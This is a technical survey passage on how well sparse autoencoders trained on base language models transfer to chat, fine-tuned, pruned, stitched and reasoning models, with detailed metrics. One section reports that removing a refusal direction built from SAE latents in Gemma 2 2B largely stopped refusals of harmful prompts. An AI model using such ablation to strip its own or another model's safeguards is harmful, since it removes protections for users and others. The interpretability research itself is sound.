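Papers often mention only that they excluded certain tokens, which could mean either of the first two treatments. The choice hardly changes variance explained, because an error at one position doesn't affect the score at another. But it can change the loss a great deal, as the Qwen chat results show.

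Passing the original activation through is easiest to justify for a start-of-sequence token. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is the same in every text and can't give the later layers any information that the SAE has lost. A newline in the middle of a text, or a template token after the user's message, can carry information about what came before. Passing those through could hide the SAE's failures, so the score should come with a count of such positions.

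Filtering by position can miss extreme-norm activations. Excluding the first position cut the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without a start-of-sequence token, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position, presumably because other tokens had become attention sinks. A norm threshold can catch extreme activations at any position, but the cutoff needs to be checked at each layer. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, a cutoff of 10 times the median norm removed 0.8% of activations, and a cutoff of 20 times removed none.

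Another option is to pass through only the PC1 component and let the SAE reconstruct the rest of the vector at every position. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs this way, and in Qwen-2.5-7B the loss increase fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Nobody seems to have tried this with a transferred SAE, though it would at least keep the host's sinks mostly intact. Training the base SAE a little further on chat activations also repairs most of the damage, but the result is no longer a test of the original SAE.

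For a test on conversations, the safest design would leave the start-of-sequence token's activation unchanged, splice at the template tokens after the user's message, and report results for those template tokens separately. Running the native SAE the same way would show whether a poor score on them comes from the transfer or from the tokens themselves.

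## Chat text and long contexts

Testing a base model's SAE in a chat model on conversations changes both the model and the text, because base SAEs usually train on web pages and other documents. If the change in text causes most of the drop in loss recovered, researchers could train one SAE on conversations run through the base model and use it for every chat version. If the change in model causes most of it, each chat version needs some SAE training of its own.

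### Separating the new text from the new model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the text first and then the model to separate the two effects. They trained TopK SAEs on six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. They used SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, training each SAE on 2 billion tokens. They placed the SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, so they did not test the last layers. They excluded start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens.

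They ran each SAE in the base model on SlimPajama, in the base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, and in the chat model on the same kind of conversations. For comparison, they trained native SAEs on the chat models, using 500 million tokens of conversations.

| Comparison | Difference in FVU |
|---|---|
| Base SAE in the base model, chat text against web text | about 5% higher |
| Base SAE on chat text, chat model against base model | 2% to 3% higher |
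| Both changes together | 7% to 8% higher |
| Base SAE against native SAE, chat model on chat text | about 9% higher |

The paper gives these differences as percentages without specifying whether they are percentage points or relative changes. They are most likely percentage points, since FVU is itself a share. An SAE that misses 20% of the variance would miss 25% after a rise of 5 percentage points, but only 21% after a relative rise of 5%.

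On either reading, changing the text hurts the SAEs' performance about twice as much as changing the model. The 9% gap to the native SAEs therefore overstates the effect of changing the model, because the native SAEs were also trained on conversations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for the same conversations would show how much of the gap the text alone can close, but the study doesn't include one. However, the native SAEs were trained on a quarter as many tokens as the base SAEs, and more training might have widened the gap.

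In their Mistral tests, Kissane and colleagues changed the model first and then the text. The next table shows the variance explained by SAEs all trained on the Pile.

| Host and text | Base SAE | Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, Pile | 68.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral Instruct, Pile | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Mistral Instruct, users' prompts | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Instruct, its own answers | 49.7% | 54.4% |

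Loss recovered on the Pile falls 7 points when the base SAE is moved into the Instruct model. It falls another 11 points when the text changes from the Pile to the model's own answers, so changing the text again has a larger effect than changing the model. The native SAE drops even more on the answers, by almost 15 points, which shrinks its lead over the base SAE from 8.3 points to 4.7.

The native SAE's training text therefore affects how bad transfer looks. Mistral's native SAE had never trained on conversations, and it did only slightly better than the base SAE on the model's answers. The gap was about 9 points in Galichin and colleagues' tests, where the native SAE had trained on conversations. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and SAE designs, but it fits the later finding in Qwen 1.5 that training text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing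 the refusal direction.

### The feature drift hypothesis

Kissane and colleagues attributed successful transfer to the similarity of base and chat activations. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, which they call feature drift. A base SAE would then keep working in the chat model even where the activations differ, because the chat activations are still made up of the same directions.

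To test this, they ran each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. They kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. For these tokens they calculated an explained ratio:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{squared error of the base SAE on } x_{\text{chat}}}{\text{squared distance between } x_{\text{chat}} \text{ and } x_{\text{base}}}$$

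A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAEs captured at least part of what the chat models had changed.

The researchers also divided the number of latents active for both vectors by the number active for either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents for each vector, the two sets shared about 18 to 67 latents.

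These results are compatible with feature drift, but they rule out few other explanations. The filter selects tokens where the two activations are far apart, which makes the denominator of the explained ratio large. For vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is 20% of the squared length. At that cutoff, a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to an error of 6% to 14% of the squared length. Whether that error is good depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the base model's activations at the same tokens, which the researchers don't report.

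A small overlap between latents could also mean that the SAE represents the chat activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because FVU rises only slightly. But they averaged FVU over all tokens in conversations, while they measured the overlap on web text, at the tokens where the models differ most. It would help to know how many latents are shared by two base-model activations that are as far apart as the base and chat activations. If that number is also 18 to 67, distance alone would explain the small overlap.

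### A test on refusals

The same study gives stronger evidence from refusals in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 15, Galichin and colleagues calculated the chat model's refusal direction from the last token before its answer. They then selected two sets of 64 latents from the base SAE, one using the chat model's activations and the other using the base model's. Each set contained the latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. They combined the latents in each set to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.

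| | Latents selected in the chat model | Latents selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the combined direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Only 5 latents appeared in both selections. The base SAE therefore contains directions that can control refusals in the chat model, but searching for them by running harmful instructions through the base model would mostly select the wrong ones. This is consistent with Kazei's "As" latent in Qwen3, which also gained a role that could not be found from the base model's text.

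The match is still far from complete, since a cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The researchers also fitted the latents' weights to the refusal direction, so the experiment shows that the combination works, but not that each latent is related to refusal. Some of the difference between the two selections may reflect their cosines, since a direction closer to the true one should have more effect.

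### The Qwen2.5 exception

In the Qwen2.5 models, the base SAEs' FVU hardly changed in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in the base models' training, which would leave less for fine-tuning to change.

This could explain why moving to the chat model did little damage. It explains less well why chat text had little effect within the base model, because the SAEs were trained only on SlimPajama. A model may have seen many conversations, but an SAE trained on its activations on web text could still lack features that conversations use.

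Extreme-norm activations may be another explanation. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction, PC1, held 99.7% of the variance even after excluding the first position of each text. If an SAE reconstructs that direction well, all other errors can add at most about 0.3 percentage points to total FVU. If moving to chat text raised the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 25% to 35%, total FVU would rise by only 0.03 percentage points, and the SAE would seem to transfer perfectly.

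Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. A few extreme vectors carry more weight in passages that short than in longer texts, so the effect may have been weaker in Galichin and colleagues' tests. Excluding start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens would not necessarily have removed it. Calculating content FVU, which leaves out PC1, would show whether Qwen2.5 is a real exception.

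Galichin and colleagues didn't splice their SAEs into the models to measure next-token loss, so they report no figure for loss recovered. Their 9% gap can't be converted into nats either, because a larger gap doesn't always mean more extra loss. In Mistral, an 8.3-point gap in variance explained came with 0.014 nats of extra loss on the Pile, while a 4.7-point gap came with about 0.03 nats on the chat model's answers.

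### Loss on the chat model's own answers

The figures for Mistral's answers come from a small test on Alpaca, a collection of instructions for fine-tuning chat models. Kissane and colleagues had Mistral's Instruct model answer about 50 of these instructions with greedy sampling. They spliced each SAE in at the answer tokens only, then at the prompt tokens only, and measured the loss on the same tokens each time. They also ran the test on Qwen 1.5's chat model and excluded extreme-norm activations throughout.

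| Host | Tokens | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | answers | native | 168 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 97.67% | 54.4% |
| Mistral Instruct | answers | base | 190 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 97.42% | 49.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | prompts | native | 95 | 3.25 | −0.08 | 100.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Instruct | prompts | base | 147 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 99.95% | 52.3% |
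| Qwen 1.5 chat | answers | native | 43 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 95.87% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 chat | answers | base | 30 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 95.13% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 chat | prompts | native | 31 | 4.20 | 2.35 | 78.3% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 chat | prompts | base | 58 | 4.20 | −0.51 | 104% | 55.3% |

On Mistral's answers, the base SAE increases loss by 0.33 nats, but only about 0.03 of that is due to transfer, since the native SAE causes the rest as well. Both splices do a lot of damage, lowering the typical probability of an answer token from 85% to 63% with the native SAE and to 61% with the base SAE. Loss recovered is still over 97% despite this damage because the ablated loss is so high.

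The native SAE raises Mistral's loss by 0.30 nats on answers and by only 0.08 on the Pile. Greedy sampling probably explains part of that difference. Every answer token was the clean host's first choice, so most disturbances will lower its probability. In Pile documents, the correct token is often not the first choice, so a disturbance can also raise its probability. The SAE's poorer reconstruction of chat text probably explains the rest.

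On Qwen's answers, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.69 nats and the native SAE by 0.58. The order was the opposite in the earlier test on documents from the Pile, where the base SAE raised the loss by 0.24 nats and the native SAE by 0.43. This supports the suspicion that the base SAE did well on documents partly because it dropped some effects of fine-tuning. Losing those effects can help the chat model predict web text, but it makes the model worse at predicting its own answers. The base SAE also had fewer active latents than the native SAE on the answers, so transfer may not be responsible for the whole gap.

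The test used only about 50 instructions per model and had no error bars, so small gaps like Mistral's 0.03 nats need confirmation. In the larger test on Gemma 2 9B, with 1,024 rollouts, base and native SAEs were also close on loss.

### Why users' prompts are a poor yardstick

On users' prompts, the base SAE appears to recover almost 100% of the loss in Mistral and more than 100% in Qwen. Qwen's native SAE recovers only 78.3%, even though it explains 12 percentage points more of the variance than the base SAE.

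The clean losses help explain these results. Qwen's chat model has a loss of 4.20 on the prompts, compared with 2.99 on the Pile and 0.62 on the answers. It typically assigns a prompt token a probability of about 1.5%. Instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write. Lieberum and colleagues give the same explanation for the cases in which a base SAE lowered the loss of Gemma's chat model on prompts.

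As on web documents, a base SAE that drops part of what fine-tuning added may make the host predict more like the base model, and so predict human-written prompts better. A perfect reconstruction would recover exactly 100% of the loss, so a score of 104% is evidence that the SAE changed the host's predictions.

Mistral's 99.95% loss recovered isn't evidence of a faithful reconstruction either. The base SAE misses almost half the variance at those tokens, and lower loss at some tokens may cancel higher loss at others. KL divergence would reveal such changes.

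The SAE's accuracy on prompts still matters, because the chat model's answer depends on the prompt. One could test this by splicing in the SAE at the prompt tokens and measuring the KL divergence on the answer. Kissane and colleagues scored only the tokens at which they spliced, so they did not measure this effect.

### What happens further into a text

Conversations also differ from training documents in length. Alpaca-style instructions are short, but a long chat or a pasted document can be far longer than the sequences the SAE was trained on.

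He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents from L-Eval, a long-text benchmark, cut to 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the mean squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The error had roughly levelled off by that point.

The rise is fairly small. If the variance of the activations stayed the same, an SAE that left 25% of it unexplained on the training data would leave 28% unexplained at the end of these documents. However, the SAEs used 10% more latents, which normally reduces the error, so the increase would probably have been larger at equal L0. L-Eval documents differ from the SlimPajama text that the SAEs trained on, so the difference in text may account for some of the 12% rise. Comparing the results with those for the first 1,024 tokens of the same documents would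 remove that effect.

The host model was almost certainly the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, because He and colleagues describe their test on the instruction-tuned model separately. The result is therefore about context length and doesn't measure transfer to a different model. They report no loss for these documents.

Lieberum and colleagues looked at the effect of position within 1,024-token sequences, again in a base model, Gemma 2 9B. They used middle-layer SAEs with about 131,000 latents.

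| Where the SAE sits | How its reconstruction error changes with position |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | rises quickly over the first few tokens, then keeps rising more and more slowly |
| Attention output | rises, and is almost flat after about 100 tokens |
| MLP output | peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly |

They suggest that attention layers do more when they have more earlier text to draw on, while MLP layers do much of their work on short phrases. The curves had similar shapes in other models and layers. Their measurements of the loss increase were too noisy to show a reliable trend after the first few tokens.

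An SAE can score better on short texts simply because errors are smaller at early positions. In a hypothetical case where the error is 0.5 at each of the first 100 positions and 1.0 afterwards, the average would be 0.61 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.95 on texts of 1,024 tokens. Anyone who compares a base SAE's score on short chats with a native SAE's published score on long documents could mistake the effect of text length for good transfer.

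Reconstruction error also doesn't measure how the damage from a splice builds up over a long text, because errors at different positions combine only in the layers above the SAE. An attention head in those layers at position 8,000 can draw on thousands of reconstructed activations, and their errors might average out or add up. Finding out which happens requires measuring the loss or the KL divergence at each position.

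### Multi-turn chats and reasoning traces

A limited search, which may have missed some studies, found no test that splices a base SAE into a chat model and reports the loss by conversation turn, on long reasoning traces, or beyond 8,192 tokens. He and colleagues used WildChat histories, which probably include multi-turn conversations, but they report only one average for each SAE. Lieberum and colleagues suggest multi-turn rollouts as future work.

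Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000 tokens, so the longest test covers only a sixteenth of its range. Long conversations repeat the template tokens at every turn. Chat-specific latents are often active at those tokens, so a base SAE's errors there could affect every later answer. An evaluation could measure this by splicing a base SAE and a native SAE separately into the chat model, then comparing the KL divergence on the first, fifth and tenth answers of the same conversation.

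Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, raise a similar question. *From Outcome to Representation*, for example, sidesteps transfer by training its SAE directly on reasoning text. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of reasoning traces that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote on mathematics, science and code. The study tracks FVU during training. When it intervenes on latents, it adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations:

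$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$$

Without an intervention, the host model receives its original activations, so the loss increase is zero however poor the SAE is. This setup is sensible for studying one latent without disturbing the rest of the model, but it does not measure how much of the model's reasoning the reconstruction alone would preserve.

A base SAE may cover part of what reasoning models do. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ward and others, which found that a direction already present in a base model drives backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces amplified the direction's effect. A base SAE might therefore have a latent for that direction, but over a trace thousands of tokens long, the SAE's other errors have many chances to change the final answer.

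## Models changed too much for direct reuse, and ways to adapt the dictionary

At the middle layers of Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, an SAE trained on the base model works in the chat model once the experimenter deals with extreme-norm activations. In Gemma 1 2B, it fails even on ordinary tokens. Researchers have looked for ways to predict such failures and to adapt an existing SAE with less training than a new one needs.

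### The failure in Gemma 1 2B

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B, near the middle of the network. As in their other tests, they used the Pile and left out activations with extreme norms.

| Host | SAE trained on | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B chat | chat (native) | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
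| Gemma 1 2B chat | base (transferred) | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
| Gemma 1 2B base | base (native) | 39 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.63% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 1 2B base | chat (transferred) | 6,928 | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% | −266,213% |

A variance explained of −1,499% means that the base SAE's squared error is about 16 times the variance of the activations. Its errors are then roughly four times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean, so returning the mean for every token would have been far more accurate. The multiple depends on the averaging method. Pooling over tokens would make it about 28, since the base SAE's mean squared error was 40,534 and the native SAE's results imply a variance of about 1,450.

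Even with 25% of the loss recovered, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 4.4% to 0.004%. A model that ignored the text and predicted each token from its overall frequency would probably have a lower loss than 10.12.

In the other direction, the chat SAE activates about a fifth of its latents on each token of the base model. The loss rises by 96 nats, nine times the rise under zero ablation. A uniform guess would give a loss of 12.45 nats, so the spliced model must be making extremely confident wrong predictions.

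The chat model's own SAE raises the loss by only 0.06 nats, so the model's activations aren't unusually hard to reconstruct. The base SAE also fails on the chat model's answers to about 50 Alpaca instructions, where it raised the loss from 0.32 to 19.45, compared with 0.72 for the chat model's own SAE, so the choice of web text doesn't explain the failure.

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to how much the two models' weights differ. Tom Lieberum had found that the weights of the base and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B differ much more than those of other base models and their fine-tuned versions. The explanation is plausible but rests on one failed pair, and the size of a weight change doesn't determine whether an SAE still works. Rotating the whole residual stream would ruin the SAE, while an equally large change confined to the layers above it would leave its input unchanged.

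Fine-tuning may also have scaled up the activations. If the reported errors are on the same scale, the activation variance is about four times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Rescaling the chat activations before encoding them would show how much of the failure comes from their size. Rescaling didn't help in Gemma 2 9B, but the base SAEs already worked well there.

### A Python fine-tune of the same model

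Kutsyk and colleagues found a similar failure in a version of Gemma 1 2B fine-tuned to write Python code. Its developer had started from Google's chat version, so the model had been fine-tuned twice. They used an existing SAE trained on the base model, with 16,384 latents at layer 6, and ran it on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, again excluding activations with extreme norms.

| Host | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss increase | Variance explained | Latents never active |
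|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B base | 54 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 97% | 48.1% |
| Python fine-tune | 85 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −1,027% | 0.1% |

The squared error grows from 3% of the variance to about 11 times the variance. The experiment has no native SAE for comparison, but an SAE that does so much worse than predicting the mean activation has clearly failed. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the Python training and the earlier instruction tuning. Kissane and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning alone could have caused the failure.

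Only 85 of this SAE's latents are active per token, so it doesn't fail because thousands of latents are active at once. Almost half of its latents were never active in the base model, and nearly all of those became active at least once in the Python model. Most of these newly active latents probably did little harm, since among the 100 that the researchers sampled, the highest value was 1.1 and the average change was tiny. The larger errors must come from elsewhere, such as directions that the SAE lacks or latents that take the wrong values.

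The researchers also sampled 1,000 ordinary latents and compared their values in the two models on the same text. The average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.958 for the Mistral mathematics fine-tune. About 10% of the latents had a correlation above 0.8. These latents might still detect the same things in both models, even though the SAE as a whole is useless for splicing.

That 10% needs confirmation. The sample could include latents active on only 1 in 100,000 tokens, or two or three tokens in the 256,000-token test. For latents that rare, one strongly activating token can produce a high correlation. The researchers say the result could be noise, and they didn't inspect what the latents responded to.

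### Predicting whether an SAE will transfer

Besides activation similarity, Kutsyk and colleagues suggest using the distance between the models' weights to predict, with little compute, whether an SAE will transfer. But their two fine-tuned models, with cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.67, are too few to tell where between those values transfer breaks down, or whether it declines gradually.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify images. They trained a TopK SAE on the original model's image representations and ran it on several fine-tuned versions. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to each other.

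| CLIP version | CKA with the original | FVU of the original SAE | Overlap in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the representations | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |

The SAE's error rises as similarity falls, which supports the idea that similarity can predict how well an SAE transfers. But all four versions come from one model, and the SAE reads the final image representation, so the test is more like using an SAE at the last layer of a language model than at a middle layer. CKA can also miss changes in the active latents. The SAE reconstructs the activations of the version with a CKA of 1.00 nearly as well as the original's, yet a third of the active latents have changed.

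CKA could also fail completely as a predictor, because it stays at exactly 1 when all the activations are rotated, even though the SAE's directions would no longer fit them. Cosine similarity does detect a rotation, but a large mean vector can hide other changes. In the earlier example, a layer's activations on two tokens are (10, 2) and (10, −2). If fine-tuning swapped them, the cosine between old and new would still be 0.92, although the difference between the tokens would be reversed. Subtracting the mean first would give a cosine of −1. Doing so matters most in models such as Qwen2.5, where one direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

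*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample for the distance between weights. It tests Gemma Scope SAEs on models pruned in two ways. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, while Wanda also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight usually are. When both methods remove the same number of weights, Wanda changes the weights by at least as much in squared distance, because removing the smallest weights minimizes that distance.

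| Gemma 2 2B | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 26.7% | 89 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 28.3% | 93 |
| Magnitude pruning, 30% removed | 36.9% | 53 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% removed | 53.3% | 58 |

With 30% of the weights pruned, Wanda harms the SAE much less than magnitude pruning does, even though it moves the weights at least as far. Wanda also does less harm in Gemma 3 1B with half the weights pruned, where the FVU is 2.4%, compared with 7.7% for magnitude pruning. Pruning differs from fine-tuning, but the result shows that the harm to the SAE depends on which weights change as well as how much they change.

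The rise in clean loss, which most splicing tests already report, is an alternative but inconsistent predictor of how well an SAE transfers. On the Pile, the chat version's loss exceeds the base version's by 0.19 nats in Mistral, 0.70 in Qwen 1.5 and 1.02 in Gemma 1, and reconstruction worsens in the same order. But the Python model's loss on FineWeb is only 0.64 nats above the base model's, a smaller rise than Qwen's, yet the base SAE failed.

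A predictor may not save much work. Measuring activation similarity requires running both models on some text, and passing the fine-tuned model's activations through the SAE then adds very little computation and gives the FVU and L0 directly. Weight distance needs no text, so it could still help someone sort through thousands of fine-tuned models before running any of them.

### Training the base SAE a little further

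When a base SAE transfers poorly, one can repair it with little compute by continuing to train it on the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral with 5 million tokens of the Pile, compared with the 800 million they had used to train each SAE from scratch. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty but used batches of 256 tokens instead of 4,096. The additional training therefore used 1/160 as much data as training from scratch, but about a tenth as many updates. For Qwen 1.5 they used 2.5 million activations.

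They then tested the SAEs on the Pile with all tokens included.

| Host | SAE | L0 | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | base, not adapted | 170 | 0.14 | 98.38% | 32.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | base, adapted | 86 | 0.11 | 98.75% | 65.4% |
| Mistral Instruct | native | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 chat | base, not adapted | 46 | 0.70 | 93.08% | −160.2% |
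| Qwen 1.5 chat | base, adapted | 28 | 0.39 | 96.06% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 chat | native | 28 | 0.43 | 95.73% | 76.2% |

Based on the percentages, using the base SAE instead of the native one in Mistral adds 0.055 nats of loss before adaptation and 0.023 after it, so further training removes a little over half the gap. The adapted SAE has fewer active latents than the native SAE, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

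Most of this gain comes from learning to handle extreme-norm activations. When the researchers excluded those, the unadapted base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss, slightly more than the adapted SAE does on all tokens. But it used 126 active latents per token, while the adapted SAE uses 86. Adaptation therefore made the SAE sparser as well as fixing its failure on a few tokens.

Qwen's adapted and native SAEs are easier to compare because they have the same L0. The adapted SAE has a slightly larger reconstruction error but raises the loss by 0.04 nats less. Since a chat model's loss on web text is an unreliable guide, that small advantage doesn't show that adaptation is better than training from scratch.

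The experiment didn't include the tests that would matter most for studying a chat model. Both the extra training and the scoring used the Pile, so the results don't cover chat text. The researchers didn't compare how interpretable the adapted and native latents were. They also didn't adapt the base SAE for Gemma 1 2B, where the repair is needed most. Further training might work there too, but an SAE whose initial error is many times the variance could need far more than 5 million tokens. Its latents might also have to change so much that their old labels would no longer apply.

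### How Google made its chat SAEs for Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released on 19 December, applies this kind of adaptation to a whole suite. McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and trained on the chat models' answers. Unlike Kissane and colleagues, they therefore adapted the SAEs to the new text and the new model at the same time.

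They report that starting from the base SAE speeds up training and makes it easier to reach the intended L0. It also makes the two models easier to compare, because the adapted SAE inherits the base SAE's latent numbering, which would be arbitrary if it were trained from scratch. Latent 500 in the chat SAE started as latent 500 in the base SAE, so a researcher can see how far its direction moved during the extra training.

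McDougall and colleagues cite the earlier base-to-chat experiments as evidence that this approach preserves both reconstruction quality and the interpretability of latents. The published experiments support the claim about reconstruction, but they don't directly support the one about interpretability, which Kissane and colleagues list among the things they hadn't evaluated. A latent's number can be used to trace it to the original latent, but researchers still have to check whether it means the same thing after the extra training.

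Gemma Scope 2 uses another technique that could help with transfer. For a few SAEs, the developers added a final stage of training that takes the model's predictions into account:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\, D(p\,\|\,q)}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{D(p\,\|\,q) + 10^{-8}}$$

Here MSE is the reconstruction error, $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after splicing, and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL divergence. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and training treats it as a constant. Without it, the balance would depend on the layer and on how well the SAE already works.

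Training a base SAE this way inside a chat model would directly reduce the damage that a splicing test measures, so the score would be weaker evidence about the original dictionary. The training could lower the KL divergence by fixing the errors that most affect next-token predictions while leaving others in place, so a report on such an SAE should still include variance explained.

### Stitching models of different sizes

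An SAE can't run directly in a model whose activations have a different number of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get round this with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They fit one map up from a small model A to a larger model B, and another back down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$$

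In an earlier version of the paper, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the researchers ran both models on the same web pages and trained the maps to turn each model's activations into the other's. They added a penalty that makes the maps undo each other, so that a vector mapped from the larger model to the smaller one and back ends up close to the original. They fixed a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

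The combined procedure takes an activation from the larger model, maps it down, runs the small model's SAE on it and maps the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are affine, they can be absorbed into the SAE's own weights:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc}, \quad W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \quad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

The result is an ordinary SAE for the larger model, with the same number of latents. The next table shows how it performs before further training. The last column gives the damage from mapping activations down and back up with no SAE in between.

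| Small model → larger model | FVU, original → transferred | Loss increase, original → transferred | Loss increase from the maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% → 52% | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 11% → 39% | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 21% → 42% | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.30 |

These results are much worse than those of most base-to-chat transfers. One reason is that GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so the SAE's reconstructions can't use a quarter of the larger model's dimensions.

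In GPT-2 the maps alone do almost no damage, so the missing dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The SAE seems to lose something that the maps preserve. When the small model finishes the forward pass on activations mapped down from the larger model, its loss rises from 3.07 to 3.35, so these activations aren't quite like its own. The map may store some of the larger model's information in directions the small model rarely uses. An SAE trained only on the small model would have no latents for that information and would drop it.

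The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, including the computation needed to fit the maps. The 50% in Chen and colleagues' abstract is the top of that range. With small dictionaries the saving disappeared, because fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

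The saving is also smaller if the small model's SAE has to be trained only for this purpose. A full training run takes about $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for the Pythia 70M SAE and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for the 160M one, so halving only the second reduces the total by about 30%. These estimates leave out the compute needed to run the language models and collect activations.

Some latents transfer better than others. The researchers used a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the content. Latents that stayed active, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly kept their role in the larger model. Latents that depended on content tended to transfer either well or badly, with fewer in between.

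Chat models may be harder to stitch. When the researchers stitched the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, directions for following formatting instructions transferred only weakly. They suspect the cause is the chat template tokens, which don't appear in the web pages used to fit the maps.

The method could also show why the base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma 1 2B. The base and chat models have the same number of dimensions, so an affine map between them wouldn't have to discard any. In the Pythia experiments, fitting the maps took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE. If the base SAE worked with the map, fine-tuning would mostly have rotated, stretched or shifted the old representation. If it still failed, the chat model's activations would probably contain something the base SAE had never learned.

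### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models raise the same question, because they undergo long additional training. Two studies compare a model before and after such training, but neither tests an SAE trained only on the earlier version. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a crosscoder trained on both models.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one SAE per layer on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, then use each SAE unchanged on every checkpoint. Their main model is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

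They found that the training changed the model gradually and mostly in a few latents. The largest change in any latent's average value was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. The latents that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

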